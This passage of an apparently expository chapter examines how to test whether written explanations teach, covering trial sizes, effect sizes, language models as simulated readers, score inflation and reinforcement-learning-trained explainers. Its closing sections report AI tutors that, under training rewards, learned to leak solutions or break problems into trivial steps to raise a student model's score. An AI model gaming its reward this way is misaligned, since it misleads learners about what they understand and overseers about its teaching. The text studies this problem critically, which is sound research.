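### Getting more information from each reader

Researchers can reduce the cost by measuring what readers know beforehand and adjusting for it. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the pretest score, as in the gain formulas described earlier. A better one is usually to treat the pretest as a covariate, a variable that helps predict the final score. The researcher estimates how strongly the two scores are related and compares the texts using the part of the final score that the pretest does not predict. If the correlation between the scores is r, the number of readers needed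 falls to approximately

(1 − r²) × 16 / d²

Adjusting for a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the outcome would cut the number of readers needed per version from 550 to about 280. With a correlation of 0.3, the comparison would still need 500, so a poorly chosen pretest barely reduces that number.

In a crossover design, each person reads both kinds of text. The two texts have to cover different topics, so one reader might get the original text on heart valves and the simplified text on the liver, while another gets the simplified text on valves and the original on the liver. The researcher can then compare each reader's two scores, which removes much of the effect of differences in ability between readers.

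If scores on the two topics correlate at 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many people as one in which each person reads one text. Each person reads twice as much, so paid time falls by about half. Half the participants should start with the simplified text, since people may get tired or learn what kind of questions to expect. Soós and colleagues used a similar rotation in their science-news study. The design does not solve the problem of having too few texts.

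When researchers have many drafts to compare, they can use fewer readers by dropping the weak drafts early. Testing 16 drafts on 400 readers each would take 6,400 people. A researcher could instead test each draft on 50 people, the best four on another 200 each, and the best two on 400 new readers each, which would take 2,400 people. The first round might discard the best draft, but it is unlikely to discard every good one.

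An algorithm can revise the choice between texts after every reader. In 2016, Joseph Jay Williams and his co-authors described AXIS, a system that collected explanations of mathematics problems from learners and chose which ones to show to later learners. Its method, Thompson sampling, kept an estimate of each explanation's quality and of how uncertain that estimate was. For each new learner, the system drew a random value from the plausible range for each explanation and showed the one with the highest value. The learner's response then updated the estimate. Good explanations appeared more often as evidence accumulated, while uncertain ones could still be shown.

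AXIS chose explanations using ratings of how helpful they were, so it could have favoured explanations that merely felt helpful. Williams and his co-authors therefore tested the chosen explanations in a randomised experiment. Learners who saw them learned more than those who saw only the answers to practice problems. Their learning gains did not differ significantly from those of learners who saw an experienced instructor's explanations, but this does not prove that the two sets of explanations were equally good.

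Adaptive allocation helps learners during the experiment, because fewer of them get a poor explanation. It is less suited to measuring how much better one text is than another, because the losing text gets few readers and its score remains uncertain. A text that does badly by chance at the start may never get enough readers to correct its score. Adaptive allocation also depends on quick results. If the test takes place a month after reading, hundreds of people may read a poor draft before the first scores arrive. A researcher who wants a reliable estimate can use adaptive allocation to find two promising drafts and then compare them with equal numbers of new readers.

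### What counts as a large effect

Effects in education are often as small as 0.17. In 2020, Matthew Kraft collected results from 747 randomised trials of education programmes that measured achievement on standardised tests, and the median effect was 0.10. He proposed calling effects below 0.05 small, those from 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and those above 0.20 large. In 2019, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 large trials commissioned by funders in Britain and the United States and found an average effect of 0.06.

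Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also found that the average confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide. An interval that wide around an effect of 0.06 runs from −0.09 to 0.21, or from moderate harm to a large benefit on Kraft's scale. Even in trials with thousands of students, it often remained unclear whether a programme worked, partly because researchers assigned whole schools at random, and students at the same school tend to resemble one another.

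These figures do not show that simplifying a paragraph does more good than an average school programme, because the tests were different. The Google participants answered questions about a text while reading it or immediately afterwards. Students in the education trials typically took a general test months later, and most of its questions had little to do with any one lesson. A test written for a particular text makes the text's effect easier to detect, but provides less evidence about whether the effect will last. The effect of one rewritten chapter on an end-of-year exam would probably be well below 0.05, and even 12,800 readers would not be enough to detect it.

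### How few studies measure learning

Researchers who build AI tutors often evaluate the tutors' responses without testing what anyone learned, and cost is one likely reason. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 papers on tutoring by language models and recorded the strongest claim about learners that each could support. A paper might show only that a component worked, or that a tutor's responses followed good teaching practice. What learners did during a task was stronger evidence, measured learning gains were stronger still, and transfer or delayed retention was the strongest.

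| Evidence reached | Papers | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching, or stronger evidence | 76 | 86.4% |
| Behaviour or success during a task, or stronger evidence | 27 | 30.7% |
| Learning gains in people, or stronger evidence | 10 | 11.4% |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1.1% |

Adak and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as failure rates, because some of the papers were about simulated students or evaluation methods and never claimed that a tutor improved learning. They also looked at papers closer to making that claim. Of the 62 that specified how the tutor should teach, ten measured human learning. The same ten were among the 34 that reported any later result for a learner or a task. Papers that measured learning are less scarce in this second group, but only one of the 34 tested transfer or delayed retention.

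The audit covers a selection of papers on conversations with a tutor, not written explanations, so it can't show how often writers test their texts. It does show that researchers evaluating a product intended to teach usually choose to judge the teaching rather than measure what people learn. A response can be rated the same day, while a study of retention needs people who are willing to come back.

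The studies that did measure learning gave mixed results. Adak and colleagues cite several controlled studies in which tutors improved learning, particularly when the help was structured or adapted to the student. In another study, a conversational tutor called Ruffle&Riley engaged students more than reading did, but produced no significant advantage in short-term learning. Such a result could mean that the tutor was no better than the text or that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. The confidence interval helps to tell which. If it excludes any advantage large enough to matter, reading is probably just as good. Otherwise, the researchers need more data.

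## Language models as stand-in readers

Simulated readers are attractive mainly because they cost little. In their science-news study, Soós and colleagues compared three versions of a writing model on 300 paper abstracts, with five simulated readers per article, for a total of 4,500 readings. Human readers would have cost $18,000 at the $4 per reader estimated above.

A model can read both versions of a leaflet without the first affecting how it reads the second, which no person can do. If a question is faulty, the researcher can replace it and rerun the whole experiment the same day. But repeated runs of one model aren't independent in the way that different readers are. If the model does better with longer texts than people do, every run shares that bias, and adding runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

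### What the model already knows

A capable model is a poor test of an explanation because it may be able to answer the questions without one. It can work out the 7.8% chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer whether the figures are given as probabilities or as counts, so leaflets using either format would get full marks. It can also pick the right option from the wording of a question, even on a topic it has never seen. When Soós and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer their questions directly, it got 91.6% right, compared with 35.2% for the students, and never chose "I do not know".

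Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that telling a model to act like a beginner runs into a "competence paradox", because developers train models to be broadly capable and a prompt cannot make a model forget what it has learned. The model's mistakes may therefore be an expert's answers with errors added, rather than what someone with a mistaken idea would say.

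Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. A simulated student meant to confuse the chance of testing positive with the chance of having cancer should answer 80% to the mammogram question and make the same mistake about a test for another disease. Its explanations should follow from that confusion, even when the researcher rewords the question. It should also keep the skills such a student would have, like multiplication. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't show that any simulator meets these requirements.

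### Building a reader that forgets

Soós and colleagues built their simulator, LLMSim, from the answers of the 30 undergraduates who had read news articles, abstracts and social-media posts. They sorted the students into five types by how much they knew beforehand, how often they chose "I do not know" and how much they improved, then wrote a prompt for each type. In the prompt for "heavy abstainers", a type with eight students, they told the model to choose "I do not know" unless the answer was instantly obvious. In the prompt for "overconfident misreaders", a type with four students, they told it to skim and sometimes swap a detail such as the direction of an effect. LLMSim uses the types in the same proportions as they occurred among the students.

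The simulated reader first takes the test without the article. If a question seems technical or unfamiliar to the type of student the model is simulating, LLMSim records "I do not know". The model then reads the article and writes two short versions of what such a reader might remember, with a probability for each. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model answers the questions using only that version.

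The model assigns a probability to each option it considers, including "I do not know", and the program draws one answer according to those probabilities. If the model puts 50% on the correct option, 30% on a wrong one and 20% on "I do not know", the drawn answer will be correct half the time.

Soós and colleagues added these parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version of the simulator | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Correlation with students' gains |
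|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | −0.06 |
| Adding student types | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | −0.04 |
| Adding memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Adding "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.27 |
| Adding stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.26 |
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |

Telling the model what kind of student to be made almost no difference. Taking the article away helped more, but the model still got over three-quarters of the questions right. The largest improvements came from letting it abstain and making it state probabilities. (The students' 35.2% is lower than the 45% or so that their scores before and after reading would average, so the table may cover only some of their answers.)

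To tune the simulator, Soós and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If *p* is the share of students who gave a type of answer and *q* is the simulated share, the divergence is the sum over correct, incorrect and "I do not know" of

*p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

It is zero when the shares match exactly. For the overall shares in the table, it fell from 4.95 when the model answered directly to 0.02 in the last version. For individual questions it fell only from 5.10 to 1.93. The simulated readers made about as many mistakes as the students, but often on different questions.

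A test of explanations depends on how much readers gain from each text, and the simulator did much less well at predicting these gains. Stating probabilities brought the overall shares close to the students' but did not improve the correlation with their gains, which stayed near 0.26. If both sets of gains follow bell curves, this correlation means that the simulator puts two texts in the same order as the students about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The students' gains were noisy because each text had only ten readers, so even a perfect simulator would have had a correlation below 1.

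The simulator's errors were also large compared with the differences it would need to detect. Its share of correct answers was off by 9.9 percentage points after news articles and 5.9 after abstracts, while the students' own scores for the two formats differed by only about five points. Social-media posts needed extra rules, and the simulator still chose "I do not know" too often for them. Soós and colleagues measured these errors against the same students whose answers they had used to tune the simulator, so the errors could well be larger for new readers.

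### Testing the chosen articles on people

Soós and colleagues then used LLMSim to choose training examples for a model that writes science news. One model wrote several articles about each abstract, and the researchers kept those from which simulated readers learned something. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these articles. In a new experiment, people recruited through Prolific read articles on 20 topics from the trained model and from Qwen3-4B without the extra training. The version without the extra training drafted each article and then revised it in the role of a strict editor.

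| Measure | Draft and revise | Trained on selected articles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | |
| Correct after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |
| Normalised gain, simulated readers | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.040 |

The trained model's readers finished 2.6 percentage points ahead, but they had started 1.4 points ahead, so the raw gains hardly differed. The evidence for the trained model is therefore mainly its advantage in normalised gain. A second analysis, allowing for differences between participants and topics, found stronger evidence of that advantage (p = 0.015) but still no significant difference in raw gain.

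People preferred the trained model's article in 87% of direct comparisons, even though the difference in learning was small. Their most common reason was that they thought it more accurate. A developer who had measured only preferences would have concluded that the trained model was a far better writer.

The experiment does little to show whether choosing articles by simulation was what helped. Only the trained model had learned from thousands of examples, so training on the same articles without any selection might have worked as well. Soós and colleagues did train a model on unselected articles, but they compared it with the others using only simulated readers, who gained 0.168 from the model trained on selected articles and 0.149 from the one trained on all of them. Having people read articles from both models would show whether selection helped.

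LLMSim correctly predicted which of the two writers people would learn more from, but a random guess would be right half the time. It also underestimated the normalised gains by about half. One reason may be that the Prolific participants answered about 42% of the questions correctly before reading, twice the share of the students on whom LLMSim was based. On individual topics, simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated. Soós and colleagues advise using the simulator during development, not as a replacement for people.

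### Teaching a model something it does not know

Another solution is to test the model on something unfamiliar, so that it can't answer from prior knowledge. *SLATE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles from linguistics olympiads, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In Wik-Mungkan, an Aboriginal Australian language, *ngangk* means heart or chest, *min* means good and *way* means bad. *Ngangk min* is "happy" and *ngangk way* is "sad".

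Wu and colleagues turned 90 puzzles into lessons with 1,133 questions. For each lesson, ten AI systems made teaching slides from the same outline of the rules. The reader was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can interpret images. It first answered each puzzle's questions without slides and got 23.8% right. After studying the slides, it answered the same questions again, then attempted two near-transfer and two far-transfer questions.

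| System that made the slides | Gain (percentage points) | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +5.46 | 41.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | +5.14 | 39.9% | 12.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +3.27 | 38.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.61 | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.85 | 41.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.38 | 41.1% | 13.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −0.89 | 36.1% | 15.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.24 | 31.7% | 13.9% |
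| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −1.68 | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −2.51 | 32.0% | 16.3% |

Slides from four of the ten systems slightly lowered the reader's average score. The average gains are small compared with the variation between lessons, where results ranged from a gain of 68 points to a loss of 50. If gains had a standard deviation of 15 points across lessons, each system's average would have a standard error of 15 / √90, or 1.6 points, and many of the systems would be too close to rank. The paper's results by difficulty also conflict with its main results. Weighted by the number of lessons at each level, they give an average of +0.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of +5.46, and −3.1 for GPT-5.4 instead of +2.61.

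The reader learned from the slides' content. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.7's slides, it scored 10.4% with no information, 22.9% with the puzzle's examples and 28.0% with both the examples and the slides. When Wu and colleagues kept the slides' design but replaced their content with material on unrelated languages, the gain disappeared. Changing a key rule in ten good sets of slides cut the gain from 3.5 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale, and removing worked examples and disrupting their order cut it to 1.2. Tests with a stand-in reader can apparently detect serious faults like these, but two competent explanations differ far less.

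The puzzles did not entirely rule out prior knowledge. They include Turkish, Yoruba and Dutch, all of which appear online, and the model got 70% right on the Dutch spelling puzzle before seeing any slides. After it saw GPT-5.4's slides for that puzzle, its score fell to 40%, although it then answered both near-transfer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the slides showed words split into parts and the model copied that format in its answers. If so, the drop reflects how the model wrote its answers more than what it had learned.

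Near-transfer scores were at least 15 points higher than far-transfer scores for every system. Wu and colleagues conclude that slides help readers reuse patterns but not generalise. The questions may explain some of the gap. For Wik-Mungkan, the near-transfer questions ask for the meanings of *ngangk min* and *ngangk way*, but the outline given to the slide makers contains both answers. In the Turkish lesson, the near-transfer questions include adding the ending for "without" to the word for water, and the far-transfer questions include adding it to the word for forest, which is much the same task. Measuring how much the slides helped with each kind of question would require the reader to answer both kinds without slides as well.

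The choice of model matters as much as the choice of puzzle. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7's slides to four models of different sizes. The three larger models gained 4.0 to 5.0 points, while the smallest lost 1.4, so a researcher who used only the smallest would have concluded that the slides did harm. Human novices and experts can also favour different texts, but a small model isn't necessarily like a human novice.

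### What thirty people can confirm

Wu and colleagues compared their stand-in reader with 30 linguistics students at a Chinese university. Each student used slides from one of three systems, with ten students per system, and worked through three puzzles.

| System that made the slides | Students' gain (points) | Model's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +15.6 | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11.8 | +1.9 |
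| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −2.7 | −2.5 |

The students and the model ranked the three systems in the same order. The paper reports this as a perfect correlation with p < 0.001, but three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match the students' one time in six. A perfect match would be statistically significant by the usual standard only with at least four systems, which can be ranked in 24 orders. Wu and colleagues had also chosen the systems that the model reader ranked first, fifth and last, which are much easier to tell apart than neighbours in the ranking such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Max.

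For individual puzzles, students and the model both improved or both got worse in 72 of 84 cases (85.7%). Chance agreement can exceed 50%. For example, two readers who each improved on two-thirds of the puzzles would agree 56% of the time by chance. Most cases also relied on a single student, whose score could easily change by a question or two for unrelated reasons.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that students learn more from the two Claude models' slides than from Gemini-3.1-Pro's, and that the model reader can identify a set of slides that teaches badly. It cannot show that the other seven systems are in the right order. It also doesn't support using the model to estimate how much people will learn, since the students gained about three times as much as the model from one set of slides and six times as much from another.

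### Imitating students of a given level

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 language models 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The models first answered without further instructions, then were prompted to answer as an average student in the grade being tested.

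They placed models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

*P* = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Srivatsa and colleagues set the average student's ability in each grade to zero, which is the 50th percentile, so a model that imitated that student well would score near the 50th percentile.

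Without instructions, the stronger models scored far above the average student. The prompts sometimes brought scores close to the average, sometimes had no effect and sometimes pushed scores far below it. In grade 4 mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 89th percentile to the 45th, close to the target, but in grade 8 it fell from the 71st to the 12th. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed above the 98th percentile in grade 4 mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B dropped from the 98th to the 5th in grade 4 reading. No combination of model and prompt worked across both subjects and all three grades, and two models trained for teaching did no better than the others.

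All these models are now old. More capable ones may follow such instructions better, but they also have more knowledge to suppress. Even a model at the 50th percentile might miss different questions from the average student. The study also measured only what models could answer at one point in time, whereas comparing explanations requires a model whose answers improve after reading an explanation when people's answers would.

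Test designers use simulated students more modestly, to estimate how hard new questions will be. Published correlations between simulated and real difficulty range from about 0.40 to 0.78. By the same bell-curve conversion as before, simulated students would put two questions in the right order between 63% and 78% of the time, which could help a researcher discard questions that are far too easy before a pilot. But a model could correctly rate questions about leaking heart valves as hard without being able to tell which of two explanatory leaflets makes them easier.

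### Asking for a prediction instead

A language model can predict how people will score without simulating a reader who doesn't know the material. In 2024, Joy He-Yueya, Noah Goodman and Emma Brunskill asked GPT-3.5 to judge how teaching materials would affect different groups of students. Its judgments reproduced known results, including the expertise reversal effect. The researchers then used one model to write mathematics worksheets and another model's predictions of learning to guide the revisions. Teachers' preferences among the worksheets agreed significantly with those predictions.

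Textbooks and papers describe the expertise reversal effect, so a model may reproduce it from memory without being able to predict the effect of a new text. The teachers' agreement with the model shows only that their opinions matched, since no students were taught with the worksheets. A fairer test would use experiments whose results could not have been in the model's training data.

Soós and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 40 articles, each with its test questions, and having it rate from 1 to 5 how many of the questions a reader at high-school level could answer. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.17 with people's normalised gains, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.51, so they may have been useless or moderately informative. Such ratings mostly reflect whether the article contains the answers, but nearly all readers may find some answers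 and miss others that are stated just as plainly.

### What would justify replacing a human trial

To replace a human trial, a simulated reader would have to identify the better of two texts about as reliably as the trial does. A trial with 80% power puts the wrong text ahead only about once in 400 times. Suppose instead that a simulator is right in 75% of pairs. On a bell curve, 75% corresponds to 0.67 standard errors. By the earlier formula for a trial with n readers per text, the simulator is therefore as reliable as a trial in which

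d × √(n / 2) = 0.67

n ≈ 0.9 / d²

For an effect of 0.17, like the one in Google's trial of simplified texts, the simulator would be as informative as about 31 readers per text. That is useful for discarding weak drafts, but far short of the 550 readers the full trial needs. Researchers could also add readers until the result was clear, whereas rerunning the simulator would repeat the same errors.

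Measuring a success rate of 75% would take many pairs of texts that people have already compared and that were not used to build the simulator. If the simulator were right on 30 of 40 pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The pairs should include texts of similar quality, because most developers will need help with close decisions. The simulator should also do better than a simple rule such as choosing the longer text.

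The researcher would also have to show that the simulated reader's answers come from the text. One check is to give it the test without the text, and another is to change a fact in the text. A person who trusts the misprinted mammogram leaflet described earlier will put the chance of cancer at 46%, so a simulated reader that still answers 7.8% must be using something other than the leaflet.

A simulated reader should resemble the people who will read the text. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest, as minimum checks, that a simulated student's ability should be close to the average for its grade, rise from grade to grade and not depend heavily on the prompt. For explanations, gains from reading should also vary with prior knowledge, as people's do. Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what their simulated student knows and how that changes, on a scale from E0, where they specify nothing,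 to E4, where human data determine both the student's knowledge and its learning. LLMSim comes closer to E4 than the reader in SLATE does, because it uses human answers from before and after reading. However, it matches groups better than individual questions.

A simulator validated on immediate quizzes would still need a separate check against people's retention. The model in SLATE had access to the slides while it answered, and LLMSim's memory is a short note written moments earlier, so neither reproduces what a person forgets in a week. Developers would also have to repeat the checks after changing the underlying model. They would need to do so again if they used the simulated scores as a training reward, because the trained writing model might produce texts unlike those used to validate the simulator.

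## How scores can rise without a better explanation

Once writers or training programs optimize for high reader scores, the scores can rise without readers understanding any more than before, even if nobody cheats. If a developer generates 50 drafts of a leaflet and keeps the one whose readers score highest, those readers may have done best only because that draft happens to contain the test's answers.

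### Five ways to raise a score

Suppose a test of the mammogram leaflet asks how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. A writer can raise the score through answer leakage, which means giving readers the tested answer instead of the understanding needed to work it out. If the leaflet stated in a box that the chance of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%, nearly everyone would answer correctly, including people who could not work out the figure for another disease.

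A text sometimes should state the answer to a test question. A painkiller leaflet has to give the maximum dose, and a good test will include a question about it. The box in the mammogram leaflet is a problem only if the question was meant to show whether readers can interpret a medical test result, because the box lets them answer by remembering a number.

A writer can also cover only the tested points. In the leaflet's example, the mammogram misses 20 of the 100 women with cancer. If the test doesn't cover these 20 women, cutting the paragraph about them won't lower the score and may raise it by leaving readers more time for the rest. But a woman with a negative result then won't learn from the leaflet that she should still see a doctor about a lump.

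Caveats are especially easy to cut because they make a text longer and its main point less definite. For example, the 7.8% chance of cancer after a positive mammogram applies to women in routine screening, 1% of whom have cancer. The chance is higher for a woman who had the mammogram because she found a lump. Readers who never see that caveat may give the expected answer more readily than readers who stop to wonder which group the question means.

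Sometimes readers of one text score higher because whoever wrote the questions had that text at hand. If one leaflet calls the positive results of the 950 healthy women "false alarms" and the other calls them "false positives", a question about false alarms gives readers of the first leaflet a small advantage. A question about an example that appears in only one leaflet gives that leaflet's readers a large advantage.

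Score gains from practice questions are the hardest to interpret. A leaflet that asks readers to work through the figures for 10,000 women prepares them well for a test containing the same problem, even if its explanation is no better. But practice also helps people learn, as Roediger and Karpicke's experiments on recall showed.

Researchers can tell inflated scores from real learning by comparing gains on the test with gains on other questions that it could equally well have included. If draft A raises scores by 20 points on both sets of questions, while draft B raises them by 35 points on the test and 5 on the other questions, draft B will show the larger test gain even though its readers have probably learned less about the subject.

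### Gains that belong to one test

Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard made this kind of comparison in a US school district. They reported in 1991 that third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district replaced one standardised test with another. Scores climbed back to their old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of students, who scored about half a school year below those who had taken it when it was the official test. The rise in scores apparently reflected skill at the new test rather than better mathematics.

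Test scores can rise more than learning does, which Koretz calls score inflation. Teachers can cause it without seeing the questions, by moving time from rarely tested topics to frequently tested ones or by drilling the usual question format. Someone writing a two-page leaflet faces a similar choice when deciding how much space to give each topic.

Researchers' own tests also tend to show larger effects. In 2016, Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of education programmes and found an average effect of about 0.40 standard deviations on tests made by the researchers, against 0.20 on independent tests. In 2023, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin examined studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. They found larger effects on tests made by people with a stake in the programme, even after allowing for study quality and programme characteristics.

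The difference is only partly inflation, because a test written for a particular text detects that text's effect more easily than a general exam does. But Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test measured largely different things, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

The most important issue in comparing two texts is whether the questions favour one of them. In Guidroz and colleagues' trial, the questions came from the original texts, so any bias from the wording would probably have helped the originals.

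### Quizzes inside the text

Another Google study shows that practice questions can be hard to classify. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) tested Learn Your Way, a research system that uses AI to turn a textbook chapter into several formats. The main format breaks the chapter into short sections at the student's grade level and adds questions, pictures, memory aids and quizzes with feedback. Students can switch to slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson or a mind map.

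Sixty high school students from the Chicago area studied a chapter on how the brain develops in adolescence. Half used Learn Your Way and half read the chapter as a PDF. They had to study for at least 20 minutes and could take up to 40.

| | Learn Your Way | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average study time | 31 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Test straight after studying (out of 12) | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Test three to seven days later (out of 6) | 4.7 | 4.0 |

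Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for an education programme, but the evidence for them is modest. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an advantage in the expected direction, and got p-values of about 0.03. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled these to 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Google also funded the study and employed most of its authors.

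Only the Learn Your Way group had quizzes, unlike the PDF group, and every student in it took them. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may therefore come partly from the quizzes and feedback, which a publisher could add to an ordinary textbook without AI. The group's extra study time may have helped too. Their analysis found no significant relationship between study time and scores, but 60 students are too few to rule one out.

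The other formats may have contributed little. The 12 students who used only the main text averaged 8.6 on the first test, and the 18 who tried at least one other format averaged 9.6, but the difference was not significant. Students also chose how many formats to use, so keener students may have explored more.

The quizzes look more like good teaching than gaming, because the advantage was still there days later. But the later test was not a strict check. It had only three questions, on the same learning goals as the first test, and all the students had practised recalling some of the same material when they took the first test during the session.

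A better check would sort the final questions by whether the quizzes covered the same point. If students who took the quizzes did better only on points the quizzes covered, the quizzes taught those points and little else. If they also did better on other points or on new problems, that would suggest that answering questions helped them understand the chapter.

To find out whether the AI's rewriting helps, a researcher would need four groups: the original chapter with and without quizzes, and the rewritten chapter with and without them. Quizzes might raise scores by the same amount for both versions, while students who read the rewritten chapter score no higher than those who read the original under the same quiz conditions. A school choosing between Learn Your Way and a plain PDF could still count the quizzes as a benefit, but Google could not claim that its AI explained the chapter better.

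### Rewards from human learners

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to use learners' results to choose the order of teaching activities automatically, through reinforcement learning and related methods. Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed these attempts in 2019. The methods did significantly better than other ways of ordering activities in over half of the studies that made the comparison. They were most successful when researchers constrained them with theories from psychology.

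An experiment Richard Atkinson published in 1972 shows why the choice of score matters. His program chose which German words students practised next so that they would score higher on a test a week later. These students recalled 79% of the words on that test, compared with 38% for students who practised words in random order, even though the random-order group had given more correct answers during practice.

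Programs of this kind mostly choose among exercises that people have written, so they have few chances to leak the answer. A language model that writes its own explanations can put anything in them, including the answer. It also needs far more feedback than a classroom can supply, so developers now usually replace the human learners with another model.

### Rewarding explanations that a student model can follow

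Soós and colleagues used simulated readers only to select training examples for their science writer. Reinforcement learning gives simulated readers a more direct influence on the writer, because their score for each attempt changes the model that wrote it. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model this way to explain mathematics and coding problems.

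The teacher model receives a problem with its correct solution and writes the steps that connect them. In one example, the problem is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or greater. The model is given the solution, which is every value from 4 upwards, and has to explain why it is correct.

A second model plays the student. It does not attempt the problem. Instead, a program measures how probable the student model finds each token of the correct solution after reading the explanation, where a token is a word or part of one. The first part of the reward is

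understanding = average log-probability + α × lowest log-probability

A token's log-probability is zero when the student model assigns it a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Including the lowest value, weighted by α, keeps the teacher from neglecting one difficult step in a long solution.

This score alone would reward leaking the answer. An explanation that reads "the function takes every value from 4 upwards" makes the solution almost certain but teaches nothing. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a second term, which measures how surprising the explanation is to a student who has seen only the problem. For each token of the explanation, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the predictions of the teacher, who sees the solution, with those of the student, who doesn't. Soós and colleagues also used this measure to tune their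 simulator.

surprise = average divergence + α × largest divergence

reward = understanding − λ × surprise

The number λ sets how much surprise counts. Suppose the teacher is certain that the next token is "4" and the student gives it a probability of 0.001. The divergence is then ln(1 / 0.001), or 6.9. If the teacher first explains that x⁴ and 4x² are both smallest when x is zero, the student might give "4" a probability of 0.5, and the divergence would be 0.7. The teacher's penalty is therefore larger if it gives the answer immediately than if it works towards it.

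Cetin and colleagues then trained other models on the finished explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A small model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 49.5% after this training, compared with 46.6% when it was trained on edited reasoning by much larger models. The benchmark problems were not the ones explained, so the model had learned more than the answers in the explanations. However, it trained on 17,000 explanations, which is very different from a person reading one.

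Of the training methods in this area, this one is closest to writing a leaflet, because it produces a fixed text rather than a conversation. But its penalty on surprise suits derivations better than facts. No reader can predict that 1% of women in routine screening have breast cancer, however well the leaflet leads up to it, so the penalty would discourage the writer from including a fact the reader needs. Neither term measures whether the steps are true, so a false step to which the student model assigns high probability may incur little penalty.

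### A tutor that gives away the answer

In a conversation, a tutor can see what a student has tried and decide how much help to give. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model as a mathematics tutor, with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. After each conversation, the student model attempted the same problem several times with the tutor's words still in its context.

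The share of correct attempts was the main part of the reward. To discourage the tutor from simply supplying the solution, other language models judged whether it had leaked the answer and whether its help was appropriate. If any judgment was negative, the program subtracted a penalty λ:

reward = share correct − λ if any judge rejects the conversation

The penalty for telling the student the answer must be larger than what the tutor gains by doing so. Suppose telling makes all the student's attempts correct, while patient teaching makes half of them correct. With a penalty of 0.25, telling earns 0.75 and teaching earns 0.5, so training favours telling. With a penalty of 1.5, telling earns −0.5, so training favours teaching.

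| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, penalty 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, penalty 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of leakage. Some tutors also learned to break the solution into steps so small that the student had almost nothing left to work out, for example by asking for the sum of 2 and 3. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and the student's success, though not steadily.

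Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the fall in gain from 36.2 to 21.2 points with the strictest tutor as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But the student retook the same problem with the conversation in view, so much of the larger gain may have been copying, and the strictest tutor did not necessarily teach less. The researchers acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer, and that they had not tried the tutors with human students.

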